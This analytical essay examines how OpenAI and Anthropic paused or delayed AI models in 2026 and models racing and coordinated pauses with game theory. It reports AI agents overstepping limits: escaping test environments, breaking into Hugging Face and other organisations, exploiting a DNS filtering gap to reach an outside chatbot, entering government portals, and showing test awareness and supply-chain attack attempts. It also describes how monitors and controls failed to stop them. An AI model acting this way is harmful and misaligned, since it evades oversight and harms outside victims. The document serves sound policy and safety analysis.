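Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't sell it to the public. According to TechTrenches, a technology blog that is very critical of the company, Anthropic called the model too dangerous for general release, and Amodei later wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June. Selected partners could use it in the meantime through a programme called Glasswing. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic said it would extend the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The new partners included power, water and healthcare organisations, which suggests that Anthropic was mainly worried about hacking and wanted defenders to have the model first.

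The restriction ended for most customers on 9 June. The Next Web reports that Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. So the public waited about four months by Amodei's count, or about two months counting from the announcement.

Anthropic's policy had no written threshold for hacking that would explain the delay, because the company had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February. Anthropic probably did more than its rules required, which is to its credit, but this also means nobody could have predicted the restriction by reading the policy. Outsiders could at least see that the model wasn't on sale. According to TechTrenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, so the restriction wasn't fully effective.

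### After the Hugging Face break-in

In mid-July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment, went onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

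OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy.

OpenAI slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The dates suggest that the break-in mattered more for the two-week pause. OpenAI had resumed this training by 18 August, so the pause must have begun by about 4 August, a few days before the company made its determination about Astra on 7 August. But OpenAI may have had some of the evidence earlier, and Axios reports that the company denied simply reacting to the break-in.

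In response to the Astra finding, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out safeguards. OpenAI acted when it thought Astra might be Critical, more than three weeks before it formally rated it Critical. Of all the cases, this comes closest to a developer carrying out a consequence it had written down before the test.

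OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and on 3 September it began rolling out the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the strongest cyber functions reserved for a small group of testers. The rollout could begin two days after the rating because the framework requires safeguards rather than a waiting period, and OpenAI had spent August building them. The restriction on cyber functions had no fixed end, and OpenAI planned to widen access gradually.

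Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). This is weaker evidence because companies often launch products to a small group to find faults or to ration computing power. A restricted launch shows little about safety unless the developer attributes it to a particular result.

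### The second stop

OpenAI's new security measures failed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify someone from clues in a blog post. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and used the gap to question an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours.

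In August OpenAI said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. If that rule applied here, staff broke it about a month after the company published it, apparently through confusion rather than reluctance. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, but somebody still has to give the order.

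This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October and counts the pause as 11 days, starting on 20 September. But Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele* reports that the company decided to stop only on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites. If so, the pause lasted about six days. OpenAI may have stopped on the 20th and announced it on the 25th, but the only evidence for this is its own account.

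OpenAI had promised to resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it made that judgment itself. METR and the research group Redwood Research examined its controls and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired the safeguards then in use, but the researchers had not confirmed that it had fixed everything, according to 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей*.

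OpenAI set out its revised approach on 18 November. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on the model behaving well and on controls around it.

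These reviews could make later delays more regular than the improvised stops of the summer. But in the opening of its statement, OpenAI promises only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, and that the company will evaluate whether the protections are "sufficient". OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra under this standard, but outsiders can't tell from the wording which model the company would stop next.

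### Anthropic's two delays in training

Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before going back to its old work. Setting criteria is better than ending a pause when managers feel ready, although Anthropic chose the criteria and judged whether the teams had met them.

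On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

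By Amodei's account, then, a failed evaluation didn't cause the six-week delay. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down, but not how it would respond to a bad result.

Days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Amodei told them to take the time they needed to evaluate it. The model turned out to be less risky than they had feared, so Anthropic lost some time but never had to decide what to do about a model that had clearly failed.

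### Four questions about each case

| Case | Did a written rule call for it? | Evaluation or incident? | Was it costly, and how do we know? | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, held back February to June | Not for hacking | Apparently an evaluation | Probably; Amodei says it cost part of a lead | Yes, that it wasn't on sale; not when it was ready |
| OpenAI's pauses in July and August | For Astra, yes; for the break-in, no | Both | Probably; OpenAI reports large delays | Mostly no |
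| GPT-6 Astra, cyber functions restricted from 3 September | Yes, safeguards at Critical | Evaluation | Some lost sales, but the rest of the model was available | Partly, by trying the public version |
| OpenAI's pause in September | No | Incident | Yes, by its own account; it abandoned a model | Partly; outside groups examined its controls |
| Anthropic's pause in the summer | No | Incidents during tests | Yes, in staff time and postponed work, by its own account | Mostly no |
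| Gemini 4 Argon, restricted first access | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The restriction, but not the reason for it |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No | Neither, according to Amodei | Disputed | Not the dates; its prospectus also mentions a delay |

Only the Astra cases combine an evaluation with a consequence that the developer had announced beforehand. The other stops in training mostly followed incidents, partly because incidents are harder to dispute. A high score leaves the developer in the grey zone, where it can debate what the test measured, but nobody could seriously deny that a model that had broken into Hugging Face was capable of a break-in. Incidents also raise R because they can create victims who may tell the public or sue.

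OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a few staff use a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. A rule based only on evaluation results would have allowed staff to keep using the model.

Restrictions on release are much easier to verify than pauses in training, because customers can see whether a model is for sale but not whether a computer cluster is training one. A training pause may do more, though, about a model that is dangerous inside the company. OpenAI's new outside assessors may help, since METR is to study its largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But their access is narrower than OpenAI had promised. A researcher told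 NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, by its own figures, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after the first pause ended. The company says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. The most concrete loss is the model involved in the September incident, which OpenAI will not resume training, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The company planned to start a new run instead. How much it lost by abandoning that model depends on how far the training had progressed.

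Anthropic's summer pause cost little in wages for a company of its size. If each of the 150 engineers costs $1 million a year and they spent six weeks on security, their time cost about $17 million. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, or about $90 million a day. Any larger cost would have come from delays to features and models.

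Anthropic probably lost more by holding back Mythos. Amodei believes the company gave up a large part of a lead of several months. But when it released Fable 5 in June, the model ranked first on every major benchmark, according to The Next Web, so rivals had not yet overtaken Anthropic. Its position was closer to that of the developer in the earlier example whose rival is six months behind, and which can wait without losing much.

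Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it. TechTrenches replies that Anthropic kept releasing commercial products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed in November. Both points can be right, because a delay in pretraining affects sales only when the next model comes out late.

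Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. If the company was worth about $1 trillion, as people had expected before it listed, shareholders gained roughly $150 billion. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems that investors saw no cost in the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day when MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding it. Investors could also have learned of the delay a month earlier. According to TechTrenches, the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October said the company had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month".

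The rise also doesn't show how investors would react to a pause after a failed evaluation. In *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a hypothetical scenario posted on LessWrong, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day while it tries to fix a dangerous model. That number is a guess, but investors would learn from such a pause that something was wrong with the product, which they would not necessarily conclude from a delay that a company presented as extra care.

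The prospectus is also the best evidence against critics who doubt that the delay happened. TechTrenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But it accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Companies have reason to exaggerate their sacrifices for safety when talking to the public and to play them down when selling shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic did play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic mentioned the delay to both audiences, which makes the delay itself more believable, though not the exact dates.

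### Why they did it

The simplest explanation is that the people in charge were worried. OpenAI told the public in August that Astra might be Critical, when outsiders had no way to find this out. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept quiet. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one reporter's impression, from before any of the 2026 delays.

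Sincere concern and marketing can also go together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He sees this as a way to pull rivals towards better practices. A well-publicised delay may therefore also attract staff, which would lower D for Anthropic whatever its leaders' motives.

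TechTrenches puts more weight on timing, because Anthropic's warnings have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event. The blog admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Coincidence would explain much of it, since a company with one such event a month would be within ten days of one on about two-thirds of all dates. Anthropic also first disclosed the delay among the risk factors in a 335-page filing, which is an odd place for marketing. Marketing is a much better fit for the essay, so it may explain the publicity without explaining the delay.

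Public pressure is a better explanation for OpenAI's stops. After the incidents in July, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. If Adevărul is right about the timing, the September stop came within hours of a damaging disclosure. OpenAI also seems to have been slower when fewer people were watching. It discovered on 11 August that an agent had entered an Australian government health portal in June, but according to Mediafax it told the government only on 10 September. However, the DNS incident also gave OpenAI a good technical reason to stop.

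OpenAI also had reason to fear lawsuits. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit came after both pauses, so it could have influenced them only if OpenAI expected something like it. Anthropic told investors that it could be sued over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that a serious incident at any developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Pausing after an incident is a sensible precaution against lawsuits, backlash and regulation, even for a company that doesn't value safety for its own sake.

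A shortage of computing power could explain Anthropic's six-week delay. The company expected to receive the last of the capacity it had ordered from SpaceXAI in December 2026, so a training run starting in January would have more computers available than one starting in November. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that computing power could be a bottleneck at the company's rate of growth. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has produced evidence that a shortage caused the delay. A shortage also doesn't explain OpenAI's pauses, which stopped work on computers the company already had.

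Self-interest probably explains more of the six-week delay than critics or admirers acknowledge. Anthropic's weights are among its most valuable property, and a company about to go public has good reason to protect them from theft. The part of the delay devoted to alignment is harder to explain by self-interest, so it is better evidence of conscience. The incidents, public pressure and the risk of lawsuits seem enough to explain most of what OpenAI did, except its early disclosure about Astra.

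These motives matter because some will last longer than others. A shortage of computers ends when more arrive, and public attention may fade after a few quiet months. The threat of a lawsuit remains as long as the law is in force. Concern among a company's leaders lasts until they are replaced or persuade themselves that the danger has passed.

### How long would they stop?

Suppose a third of developers would accept no loss to hold back a dangerous model, a third would accept a loss of up to $500 million, and a third up to $5 billion. If a developer then pauses at a cost of $300 million, that rules out the first group, so the chance that it would accept a loss of $2 billion rises from 33% to 50%. A second pause at the same cost would leave that chance at 50%.

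The delays of 2026 are evidence that safety concerns can lead OpenAI and Anthropic to stop for days or weeks, give up some revenue and discard a model in training. But no rival is known to have taken the lead because of these delays, so we still don't know what either company would do if it seemed likely to lose the race by pausing.

The companies have also made only limited promises about future delays. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear, but will decide for itself when and for how long. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. The six-week delay is some evidence against this, but a company can choose a short delay without committing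 to another.

Anthropic's policy does contain the conditional duty to delay that the LessWrong scenario describes. If the company has a lead but lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, it must delay as needed until it has such an argument or loses the lead. A proactive delay doesn't show how Anthropic would apply this rule to a model that had failed, when it would also have to estimate its lead. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was already less confident than before in its risk assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what its models could do.

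Outsiders would learn most from a delay that the developer had tied to a test result in advance, that someone else could end or extend, and that continued after a rival released a better model. OpenAI's treatment of Astra meets the first condition, and none of the cases clearly meets the other two. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company in that position can accept an 11-day pause much more easily than a six-month one.

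## Whether rivals will also stop

What a developer loses by pausing depends heavily on what its rivals do. In the earlier example with a rival three weeks behind, D was $1.3 billion, including $900 million from customers lost to the rival. Kaplan gave this kind of reason for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators getting involved.

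### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than safety does, because going from full safety to none adds only 1 to a team's score.

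A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), and if that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what happens if it does.

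If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so weak teams gamble the most. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the next team divided by e, again up to 1, so it can be only as safe as its lead allows. With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
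|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Having more teams and knowing more about capabilities both usually make the race more dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

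These percentages aren't forecasts, since the model assumes that one victory settles everything. The model is also a weak argument for secrecy about safety, because its teams learn about each other's capabilities but can't watch a rival add safeguards and respond by adding their own. It does suggest that announcing a high score on a capability test may lead rivals to cut corners, because they learn how far behind they are and try to catch up.

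### Three versions of the same decision

Suppose two developers in a close race, A and B, each have a model that failed a test. As in the earlier example, each loses $400 million if both pause and $600 million if both release. If only one pauses, it also loses customers worth $900 million to the other. The earlier estimate that a joint pause would bring D below R left out the customers a developer could win by releasing while its rival waited. Including them produces a prisoner's dilemma. A's result comes first in each cell, in millions of dollars.

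| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −400, −400 | −1,300, +300 |
| A releases | +300, −1,300 | −600, −600 |

Whatever B does, A is $700 million better off releasing, and B is in the same position. So they both release and lose $600 million each, although a joint pause would have cost them only $400 million. Both would gain from an enforceable agreement to pause.

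Now suppose that a developer that releases alone loses another $800 million, because its rival's pause convinces customers, staff and courts that the danger is real. This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to pause if the other does.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −400, −400 | −1,300, −500 |
| A releases | −500, −1,300 | −600, −600 |

The developers no longer need the threat of punishment to pause, but each must be confident that the other will pause too. Pausing alone would hurt developer A so much that it should pause only if it is at least 87.5% sure that developer B will do the same.

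In the last version, A's payoffs stay the same, but B thinks the danger is imaginary. B expects to lose only $100 million by breaking its promise, whether or not A pauses.

| B welcomes A's pause | B pauses | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | −400, −400 | −1,300, +800 |
| A releases | −500, −1,300 | −600, −100 |

B releases regardless of what A does, so A releases too. Offering B a joint pause won't help, because B would rather both companies release than both pause. To stop B, someone would have to threaten it with a penalty of more than $1.2 billion, pay it a similar amount, or convince it that the danger is real.

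### A warning or an opportunity?

Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that today's race does not fit the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, though he declines to name them and says this could change. He says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, yet the policy whose rewrite he led cites a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real.

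The disagreement matters because companies in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome binding rules, while a company like B in the last table would lobby against them. We can't tell from Karnofsky's observation which game the companies are playing, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also profits when its rival pauses alone. We would need to know whether the companies would turn down a joint pause even if they trusted it to hold, and outsiders can't check this because he doesn't name them.

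The forum user aysja complained that Anthropic had not signed a public statement that it would pause if everyone else did. This is a good objection, because if Karnofsky is right about the other companies, they would refuse and Anthropic would never have to pause, while if he is wrong, the statement might start an agreement. Karnofsky says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. That is close to what aysja wanted, but Karnofsky is wary of firm commitments in general.

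Another commenter thought Anthropic would have little success recommending safeguards that it won't adopt alone, just as it is hard for a non-vegan to preach veganism. This seems less persuasive, because people can sincerely campaign for a tax without paying extra before it becomes law, and waiting until everyone must pay is sensible in a prisoner's dilemma. The criticism is fairer when a company could adopt a safeguard on its own with little sacrifice.

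B's payoffs can also change. An accident might convince its leaders that the danger is real, or its staff might make releasing alone more damaging to the company. In July 2026, AI employees called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Employees don't decide when to release a model, but R is higher for a company that expects some of them to leave.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out a five-step scheme for turning one developer's failed test into a pause for several:

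1. Developers, or outside testers, evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, and they do the same with their own similar models.
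4. The developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

The scheme does not specify how dangerous a model must be to count as failing, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. A rival could therefore avoid pausing by arguing that its model has a different design. A developer that is behind its rivals might be too eager to report a failure, since a joint pause would stop the leader as well. An outside tester would help with both problems. Developers could make a pause less disruptive by planning other work for computers that would otherwise sit idle and by not promising release dates.

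The four versions differ in what makes the other developers stop. In the first and weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, and their contracts require every developer to pause when any model fails. In the fourth, a law requires the tests and the pauses.

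In a 2023 survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But it is harder to agree on which results are dangerous enough, and the experts weren't promising that their own companies would stop.

Competition law is a major obstacle because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

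An agreement between developers to pause would probably carry the greatest legal risk. Voluntary pauses are safer if each company decides alone, but then each has less reason to expect the others to pause. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that using a third party could avoid some of the antitrust concerns. An auditor could tell developers that a model had failed without revealing anyone's prices or release plans. A court might still find that the developers were using the auditor to make an agreement, so they would be wise to get the authorities' approval first. A legal duty to pause would mostly avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

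### Pledges with penalties

The model of safety pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, described earlier, also gives conditions under which safe conduct spreads. In the model, two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Working safely costs money and moves a developer forward at speed 1, while working unsafely is free and moves it at a higher speed, s. An unsafe winner has a disaster with probability p, in which case it loses everything it gained.

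When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the risk of disaster, p, determines whether the developers' interests conflict. They do better as a group by working safely if p is above 1 − 1/s. Without an agreement, however, safe conduct spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If s is 1.5, safe conduct is better for the group but doesn't spread when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

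When developers can make pledges, some keep them, some break them and some refuse to make any. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best and occasionally try something new.

In the range where interests conflict, safe conduct spreads more when developers can make these pledges than when they can only punish unsafe work. This is partly because, in the model, developers who are willing to pledge work unsafely when a rival refuses to, so refusing gives the rival no head start. Developers who break a pledge are also slowed down as a penalty, which makes false pledges less attractive.

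The penalty has to slow the cheating developer more than it slows the developer imposing it. In one set of simulations, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher moves ahead. In another, the punisher's speed drops to zero and the cheat stays in front. An outside institution could impose the penalty without slowing the honest developer, so it is the better choice in a close race.

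The model allows for unsafe work when the risk is low, because developers may gain more from speed than they lose in disasters. That is a reasonable argument against punishing all risk-taking, but it includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster would mostly hurt other people, society would want developers to work safely even when the risk is much lower. Developers in the model's evolutionary process also have many chances to learn which strategies work, while a handful of AI companies may have only a few important races.

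### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic makes two promises to delay that depend on its competitors. The first, described earlier, is to delay while it has a clear lead but no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the strongest team uses its lead to take more precautions when all teams know each other's capabilities. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk. It must then delay until its overall protection at least matches theirs.

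Neither promise covers a close race against a rival whose safeguards are poor or unknown, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. Both also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or would dramatically speed up AI progress. A model could fail a biology safety test while being far less capable than that. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

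Convincing evidence that every competitor has strong safeguards will be hard to get. Suppose there are four competitors, each has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting convincing evidence about each one that does. If these chances are independent, Anthropic has only about a 10% chance of getting convincing evidence for all four.

Karnofsky says these commitments are meant to signal intentions, not to solve the coordination problem. He rejects a stricter rule under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its rivals were safe, because missing information could force a very damaging pause that nobody thought was right. He expects that if Anthropic found strong protection against misaligned AI, it would say so publicly and privately share evidence with other companies when it couldn't publish enough. If they did the same, he thinks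 the commitments could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom. But if every company waits for evidence that the others are safe, none has to act first.

In September 2026, the two leading AI companies publicly made the same safety pledge, but it did not require either of them to stop anything. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would match that commitment. Altman also agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development.

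A company can promise to let in evaluators much more easily than it can promise to pause, because it would lose few customers if it were the only one to let them in. Giving evaluators access could also make a later promise to pause more believable, if they can confirm to a rival that training has stopped.

### What each side would have to see

If a developer promises to pause when its rival does, it needs to know that the rival has stopped training models as well as selling them. It also needs to know when the rival plans to resume, or it may fall weeks behind before it can react. If it promises to match the rival's safeguards, it needs evidence of how well they work, and a published description is not enough.

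In the assurance game, A had to be at least 87.5% sure that B would pause. Suppose A starts out 60% sure, and the companies let an outside monitor check for secret training before either commits to a long pause. If the monitor catches 80% of cheats and finds nothing in this case, A can be about 88% sure, which is just enough. If A starts out only 30% sure, the monitor would have to catch about 94% of cheats.

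American and Chinese developers may well start with the lower level of trust. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test what those models can do, but this doesn't show what the developers are training next. A Chinese developer could also join a pause in training but could not withdraw a model whose weights it had already published. Chinese companies have the same difficulty checking what American ones are training, since the evidence for OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in training comes mostly from the companies themselves. In either country, satellites might show that a data centre exists, but not whether its computers are training a new model or serving customers.

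Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. It would also base security requirements on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to protect their model weights from each other. Bringing China into such a regime could make complying easier for American developers, because they would lose less ground while they waited and might need less security before they could resume.

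Without such a regime, a developer that refuses to pause because of China also has to protect its lead. Habryka says he has often told people who want to beat China that China would steal the weights of a really powerful American model. If he is right, pausing to improve security could preserve more of the lead than it loses.

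## Who else can see that a model failed

Outsiders can penalise a developer for breaking a promise only if they find out that it did. The developer in the earlier example, which had a reputation to protect, kept its promise in a close race only if it thought outsiders had at least a 44% chance of noticing a breach. To notice one, outsiders have to know what the threshold was before the test, which tests the developer ran, what the results were and what the developer decided. If they have an independent 80% chance of learning each of these, they have only a 41% chance of learning all four, so the developer would break its promise.

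| What outsiders must know | Public | Shared with some evaluators | Usually secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold before the test | The published framework and its earlier versions | Evidence behind some threshold decisions | How staff read unclear rules |
| Every test run | The tests a developer chooses to describe | Samples of test records | Informal tests and abandoned attempts |
| The result | Scores and summaries | Some unredacted reports and draft internal reviews | Results for most models that stay inside the company |
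| The decision | The release, and sometimes a capability rating | Very little so far | What advisers recommended and who disagreed |

Outsiders know least about the test runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run some without publishing the results, and that nobody outside can tell. OpenAI published far more about GPT-6 Astra, but 19 days later it corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had set up the original run wrongly. Readers could hardly have found that error without the test records.

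Someone also has to read what developers publish. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, worried that companies would release detailed evaluations that effectively no one reads. He wanted outside experts to check whether the tests support the developer's conclusion. Testers can learn roughly where a model's abilities end by giving it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. If they only explore what it can do, they may stop too early to say that it is below a threshold.

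### Testing before release

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, the two governments jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI. Developers also invite private groups to test their models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that outside assessors of o3 received both early versions and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Access to the final candidates matters because results from an early version may not apply to the finished product.

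More time can change what testers conclude. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. The model showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had earlier declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released anyway.

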